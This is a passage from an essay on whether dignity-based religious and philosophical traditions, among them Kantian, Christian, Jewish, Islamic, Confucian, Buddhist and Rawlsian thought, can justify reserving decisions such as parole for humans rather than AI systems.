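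People in restorative traditions would ask what the machine did after it harmed someone. If it understood what it had done to the woman with the false debt, admitted it and changed how it judged other claimants, its apology might mean more than a resentful official's. Mhlambi's account of ubuntu might even accommodate such a machine, since it emphasizes how someone lives with others rather than rationality. But the agency that put the machine in charge of the woman's case would still owe her a separate apology.

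## Can these traditions justify rules for people who do not share them?

A law that keeps parole decisions in human hands applies to every prisoner, including those who accept neither Kant nor Genesis. In the hypothetical state where boards misjudge 800 more people a year than a machine would, some of those people will be atheists, Buddhists or utilitarians. They can fairly ask why they should be misjudged for the sake of a view of persons that they reject.

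### Is dignity too vague to decide cases?

People who do not share these traditions will probably be given a justification that includes the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003), in *Dignity is a useless concept*, argued that appeals to dignity in medicine are either vague versions of more precise ideas or mere slogans. A doctor who means that patients should consent to treatment, or that staff should keep records confidential, can say so. Macklin thought dignity meant no more than respect for persons or their autonomy.

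If she is right, the prisoner who gets a correct refusal by letter may have nothing to complain about. The state has not lied to him or discriminated against him, and he would be no freer if a board had decided his case. Her argument therefore challenges the claim about human decisions as well as the vocabulary.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who had been treated for cancer, replied in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). She quotes Miles Bore's observation that patients can understand a procedure, agree to it, benefit from it and keep their privacy, and still feel a loss of dignity. The parole example is similar, since something still seems wrong after all the usual requirements are met. But Dresser's own cases concern how staff behave, such as wheeling a patient through a public corridor or bringing students in to look at her. A courteous doctor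 could avoid all of that while reading out a decision made by software.

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the same volume in *The New Republic* in 2008. UK Human Rights Blog's *The march of “dignity”* (2012) sets out his three objections. The first is that ideas of dignity vary with time and place. The second is that people trade dignity away for other things, as when they have a colonoscopy for their health. The third is that dignity can do harm, because despots demand respect for their own dignity and impose their idea of it on everyone else.

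*Pinker on Dignity* (2008), a blog post, replies that Pinker confuses moral dignity with looking dignified. Nobody thinks a medical examination denies a patient's worth. In First Things' *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, the theologian Paul Griffiths adds that Pinker's preferred concept, autonomy, is just as contested, since a Freudian and a Marxist mean different things by it. Public Discourse points out that autonomy also fails Pinker's own test, because soldiers and employees give some of it up all the time.

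These replies deal with Pinker's colonoscopy example, but he has a better point, which is that appeals to dignity let third parties condemn what the people affected have freely chosen. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-tossing, although Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by it, wanted to continue. A state could likewise invoke a prisoner's dignity to forbid him to choose an AI judge. Susienka would let some prisoners choose, so she avoids this result, but a strict Kantian may not avoid it.

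The dispute has since extended to AI. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, note that the EU's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it, and that people have appealed to dignity both for and against robots that care for the elderly. They also point out that if dignity is inviolable, no autonomous weapon can damage it, so critics of these weapons presumably mean that the victim was treated as if he had none. Rueda and colleagues would prefer that critics name the particular value at stake, such as equality or autonomy.

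Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that writers should specify which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are referring to a designer's respect for people or people's own sense of being respected. These can differ, as when a firm copies a respectful feature from one market into another where customers find it careless.

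This advice works well for the parole case. The claim becomes that the prisoner is owed recognition respect, and that whoever decides his case must have that respect for him, whatever he feels about it. People can understand and debate that claim. Macklin could rightly say that it no longer uses the word "dignity", but the claim can be made without that word.

Lamberton and colleagues also want to keep the general term "dignity". They compare it to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but is not the same as any of them. This is a good reason for researchers to measure dignity, but it is less help to a court, which has to tell a benefits office exactly what to change. They also argue that governing a system as complex as AI requires an equally complex concept, but a word with many meanings doesn't by itself give a regulator more options.

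Their defence also has a drawback, because they accept that dignity may sometimes rank below efficiency or scientific discovery. *Dignity*, a 2023 book chapter by Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues, keeps more of the traditional view by giving dignity priority over other values in extreme cases such as torture, but a correct refusal of parole is far less extreme. A careful use of the term can therefore explain to the 800 what their loss is for, but it leaves open whether that loss is too great.

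### The people these ideas left out

Some of the 800 may have a further reason for suspicion, since people who spoke of universal human worth often denied it to people like them. In a 1788 essay, three years after the *Groundwork*, Kant described Native Americans as incapable of any culture and ranked them last among the races, just below Black people. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in 2005 that Kant's "persons" did not really include people who were not white. Pauline Kleingeld replied in 2007 that Kant dropped his racial hierarchy in the 1790s. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he condemned European conquerors for counting the inhabitants of other lands as nothing. Kleingeld's reading is disputed, and even on her account Kant believed in both the hierarchy and universal human worth for years.

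Christians have a similar history with the image of God. Gratian's *Decretum*, the standard textbook of medieval church law, includes the argument that man bears God's image because he holds authority as God's deputy, and that woman therefore does not. Another passage says that she cannot be a judge. In *The Negro a Beast, or In the Image of God* (1900), the American writer Charles Carroll claimed that only white people bore the image. The Southern Baptist Convention broke away from northern Baptists in 1845 because its founders wanted slaveholders to be eligible as missionaries. It apologised in 1995, and its ethics commission now defends everyone's equal worth against AI.

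Opponents of these abuses often appealed to the same ideas. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, insisted that the slave was the image of God, and Martin Luther King preached in 1965 that "there are no gradations in the image of God". They had the better reading, since Genesis gives the image to both male and female and mentions no races. Kant's own remarks likewise conflict with his formula, because people of every race set and pursue ends. Both principles rule out the abuses, provided that everyone is first counted as a person.

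The principles themselves can also be abused, however. If worth depends on a capacity, people may be tempted to test for it. *Dignity as recognition respect* reports that a contemporary philosopher, Suzy Killmister, defines dignity as the capacity to uphold one's principles. Her definition leaves out infants, though she does not exclude them from moral concern. If worth depends on an office, some people may claim to hold it on everyone's behalf. The gift reading is the hardest to misuse because no one has to pass a test, but Carroll shows that people can still lie about who received the gift.

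This history also complicates the demand for human authority, because the people who decide have usually come from a particular group. For centuries, church courts cited scripture to keep women from judging. A law that reserves parole decisions for people should therefore also specify how they are chosen and who can remove them, since a prisoner may otherwise reasonably prefer to have an AI decide.

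### Reasons that other people can accept

Even if the traditions are right about all this, most citizens won't share any one of them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people who live under free institutions will always disagree about religion and the good life, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. Since the law coerces all of them, he concluded that officials and voters should offer one another public reasons on basic questions of justice. These are reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept as free and equal citizens.

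Rawls saw offering public reasons as a moral duty of citizens and did not want courts to enforce it. He came to think that people may argue from their religion in public at any time, as long as they offer adequate public reasons in due course. Ahn does something like this when he uses Genesis as an "explicitly limited normative analogy" and says that the rights that constrain AI need an independent justification.

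Some versions of the claim about human decisions pass Rawls's test. A right to a reviewer who can change the result is justified by the risk of error and abuse of power, which concerns everyone. Tasioulas's reciprocity is also a public reason, since it is about how citizens relate to one another when one of them judges another. Susienka's premise that someone must bear the moral weight of each decision is harder to classify. She can present it as part of treating citizens as equals, but someone could reasonably think that a fair law already treats them as equals. Under Rawls's test, a legislature could consider her argument, but the test doesn't settle whether the argument is strong enough to justify a rule.

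The strongest form of the Christian argument can't justify rules for people who don't share the faith. If the board wrongly refuses to release a secular prisoner, no one can justify keeping him in prison by telling him that God wanted human beings themselves to do the work of judging.

Some religious thinkers reject the idea that AI needs fair principles which people can endorse despite their moral differences. Machidon (2024), in *Upholding human dignity in AI*, opposes Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who holds this view. Machidon follows Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who argued in a 2004 debate with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that majorities cannot decide moral truth. Machidon fears that a value such as human dignity could fall out of favour. He cites a review of 200 sets of AI guidelines in which only 6 per cent mentioned children's rights.

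The worry is fair, but it applies more to majority voting than to Rawls or Gabriel. A majority that voted to detain an unpopular minority would fail Rawls's test, because it could not give that minority a reason they could accept as equals. Rawls also leaves religious citizens free to believe that their own doctrine is the true ground of the law, as long as they do not make it the sole ground for coercing others.

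### Agreeing without saying why

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is the best evidence that people can agree on rights without a shared philosophy. Brazil proposed that its first article describe human beings as created in the image and likeness of God. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, pointed out that China had its own traditions and was not asking to include them, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. Chang had earlier suggested adding the Confucian virtue of *ren*, a feeling for other people, which the English text translates rather weakly as "conscience".

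The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a UNESCO meeting at which a visitor expressed surprise that ideological enemies had agreed on a list of rights. They told him, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought that his own "why" was the true one, but also that people could agree on practical conclusions they justified differently, and that the UN's purpose was practical.

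Santa Clara University's *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics* defends dignity on similar political grounds. The UN Charter mentions dignity near its beginning, and the author prefers the world since then to the one before 1945, when the League of Nations' Covenant promised peace and security but not dignity or rights. This is a reasonable answer to Rueda and colleagues, who question whether an idea with Western and Christian roots can serve a global AI ethics. Ubuntu, which does not have those roots, also supports a claim to equal respect.

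Maritain saw a limit to such agreement. Rights conflict, and people who agree on a list of rights will rank and restrict them according to the values they left out of the discussion. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both sign a declaration that humans should stay responsible for AI, then disagree about whether to install a particular system, even if it is accurate.

### Does the image of God survive translation?

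An article in the American Christian magazine *Providence* claimed in November 2025 that the image of God translates into secular terms without loss. If so, Christians could make their full argument to people who do not share their faith. *AI needs to be trained on a theology of human dignity*, a Religion News Service column published in February 2026, takes nearly the opposite view. It traces respect for human life to theology, citing the American Declaration of Independence, and says that secular philosophers "will not get us there".

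The idea that every person has equal worth translates well into secular terms, and Habermas praised that translation for saving the substance of the original. Many secular people hold that a prisoner's record doesn't reduce his worth. If worth depends on a capacity, they have more trouble explaining why a man in a permanent coma has equal worth, but they can reply that they are surer of his worth than of any theory about it, as many Christians are.

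The office of steward is harder to translate into secular terms. A steward is responsible to someone, and in the secular version that means other people, such as citizens, the prisoner or later generations. Those people can release an official from his duty. If all of them preferred the machine, a secular steward could hand over the decision with a clear conscience, but a Christian one would still owe God an account. The secular version also loses the belief that God wanted human beings to do the work, which was the main reason for thinking that a correct refusal could be a failure of duty. In 2001 Habermas said that something was similarly lost in the older translation of sin into guilt under human law.

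### Jewish, Islamic, Confucian and Buddhist positions

Jews share the verses in Genesis, but not the Christian reading of the image through the Trinity. Maimonides, the medieval philosopher of Jewish law, took the image to be the intellect. The rabbis also applied the image to courts. According to the Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, judges in capital cases warned witnesses that a person stamps many coins with one seal and they all look alike, but God stamps everyone with the seal of Adam and no two are alike. They also warned them that the lives of the accused and his possible descendants depended on their testimony. Witnesses were not to testify from conjecture, and Maimonides ruled out executing anyone on even a very strong probability. The Talmud adds that a man without children should not judge capital cases, apparently because he might lack compassion. Although these rules were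 written for capital cases, they support requiring a human judge more directly than Genesis does.

Muslims have a close counterpart to the office reading. In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. The word can mean a successor or a deputy, and commentators have long disagreed about which it means here. Most avoid saying that human beings resemble God, because they hold that he has no likeness. In another verse, God makes David a *khalifa* and tells him to judge between people truthfully. Islamic stewardship can therefore include authority over other people, which Augustine thought was not part of the dominion in Genesis. According to a well-known saying attributed to Muhammad, a judge who decides in ignorance will go to hell, with no exception for one who decides correctly. By that standard, an official who signs a score he doesn't understand could be at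 fault even if the score is correct.

Confucians start from roles and character. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that people governed by regulations and punishments will avoid trouble but have no sense of shame, while those led by virtue and ritual will correct themselves. His follower Xunzi held that some people can create order, but no law can do so by itself. On this view, an office that runs on software may get good results while its officials forget how to govern well. But Confucians don't usually start from equality, and they could accept much guidance from a wiser source.

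Buddhists don't believe in a creator who put human beings in charge, most deny that anyone has a permanent self, and they extend concern to all beings that suffer. Human authority therefore matters less to them, and a Buddhist could welcome an AI system that kept more harmless people out of prison. But the Buddha identified karma with intention, so an official can't escape the karmic consequences of a cruel policy by having a machine carry it out.

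### The Rome Call

Many of these groups have signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in January 2023. Leaders from several Asian religions, including Buddhism, signed in Hiroshima in July 2024, but Confucianism has no church that could sign.

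The Rome Call follows Maritain's method. It takes its account of dignity from the Universal Declaration and lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A Buddhist can accept all six without believing in God, but none of them reserves any decision for a human being. A company could run a transparent, impartial and reliable parole system without a human parole board and claim to comply. The signatories agree on general principles that require little of them, which may explain how rabbis, imams and software companies could all sign. The agreement is still useful because it gives people in many countries a shared text to hold the companies to, but it is weak evidence that religions agree on a right to a human decision.

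### Who sets the morality?

Leo XIV raises a different difficulty in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he writes that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people set its morality. A parole system might make excellent decisions by the standards of the company that trained it, and those standards might be good, but the prisoners it judged would still have had no say in them.

Companies have tried to answer this question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2025 that ChatGPT should try to reflect the collective moral view of its users. The Religion News Service column calls this incoherent because people's conflicting moral views don't add up to a single one. The column is less critical of Anthropic, which invited comments on the "constitution" that describes how its model should behave. Inviting comments is better than nothing, but the company still decides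 which ones to adopt.

The column's solution is for AI companies to listen to explicitly religious voices, but Leo's question applies to those voices too. Cardinals, all of them men appointed by earlier popes, elect the pope. A few dozen evangelical leaders signed the 2019 statement on AI before anyone else saw it. If a company trained its model on Catholic teaching, a small group would still have set the model's morality, and a Hindu claimant would have no more say than before.

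A Catholic can reply that the Church hands on a morality it did not invent, and that people are free to leave. The first reply will convince only those who already believe it, and an engineer who thinks she has found the correct moral theory could say the same. The second is better, because someone who rejects Leo's authority can ignore his encyclical, while a prisoner can't opt out of the parole system. Leo's objection doesn't apply to religious leaders who, like anyone else, try to persuade voters, but it does apply if they gain private influence over a system that governs people of every faith.

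### Where each would draw the line

The traditions agree that humans should remain responsible, but they differ over what a machine may do. One test is a program that can grant prisoners release but never deny it, and that sends every doubtful case to a board. Jewish law has a precedent for treating the two outcomes differently. In capital cases, the Mishnah required a majority of one to acquit but two to convict, and it let the court acquit on the same day but made it wait until the next day to convict. Someone who values mercy might also welcome the program. Susienka can't so easily explain why granting release should be treated differently from denying it, because a man released without anyone considering him has missed out on recognition too. A care ethicist would want to know whether anyone had asked where he would sleep after his release.

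If the law sets a numerical risk limit and the program refuses parole to everyone above it, a Kantian who favours rules can accept the result, as long as legislators can defend the limit to the people it affects. A Christian or Muslim who reasons from stewardship would accept it only if responsible officials understood the score. A Confucian might think that such a law teaches prisoners to manage their scores instead of improving themselves, although Louisiana's rule gives prisoners no way to lower their scores.

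The order changes when the question is who should look after an elderly parent. Confucius complained that people thought it enough to feed their parents, and asked how, without reverence, this differed from feeding their dogs and horses. A Confucian son could let a program manage his father's medicines but not replace his visits, and Noddings would agree. The rule-minded Kantian, who was strict about the parole limit, has little to propose as law about the visits.

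The traditions also disagree about weapons. Leo forbids machines to make lethal decisions, however accurate the machines are. A Buddhist committed to non-violence objects to the killing itself, so an officer's careful deliberation would not make it acceptable. If that Buddhist had to choose between an attack by a human and one by a machine, and could not prevent both, she might well prefer the machine's if it killed fewer people.

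A legislature can't enact every line these traditions draw. It can give everyone the protections that public reasons support, such as an explanation, a hearing when the facts are disputed, and a reviewer with the time and power to change the result. Communities that want more can require it of themselves. A Catholic hospital could promise that a doctor will make every discharge decision in person, as long as patients know this before they arrive and have another hospital to go to.
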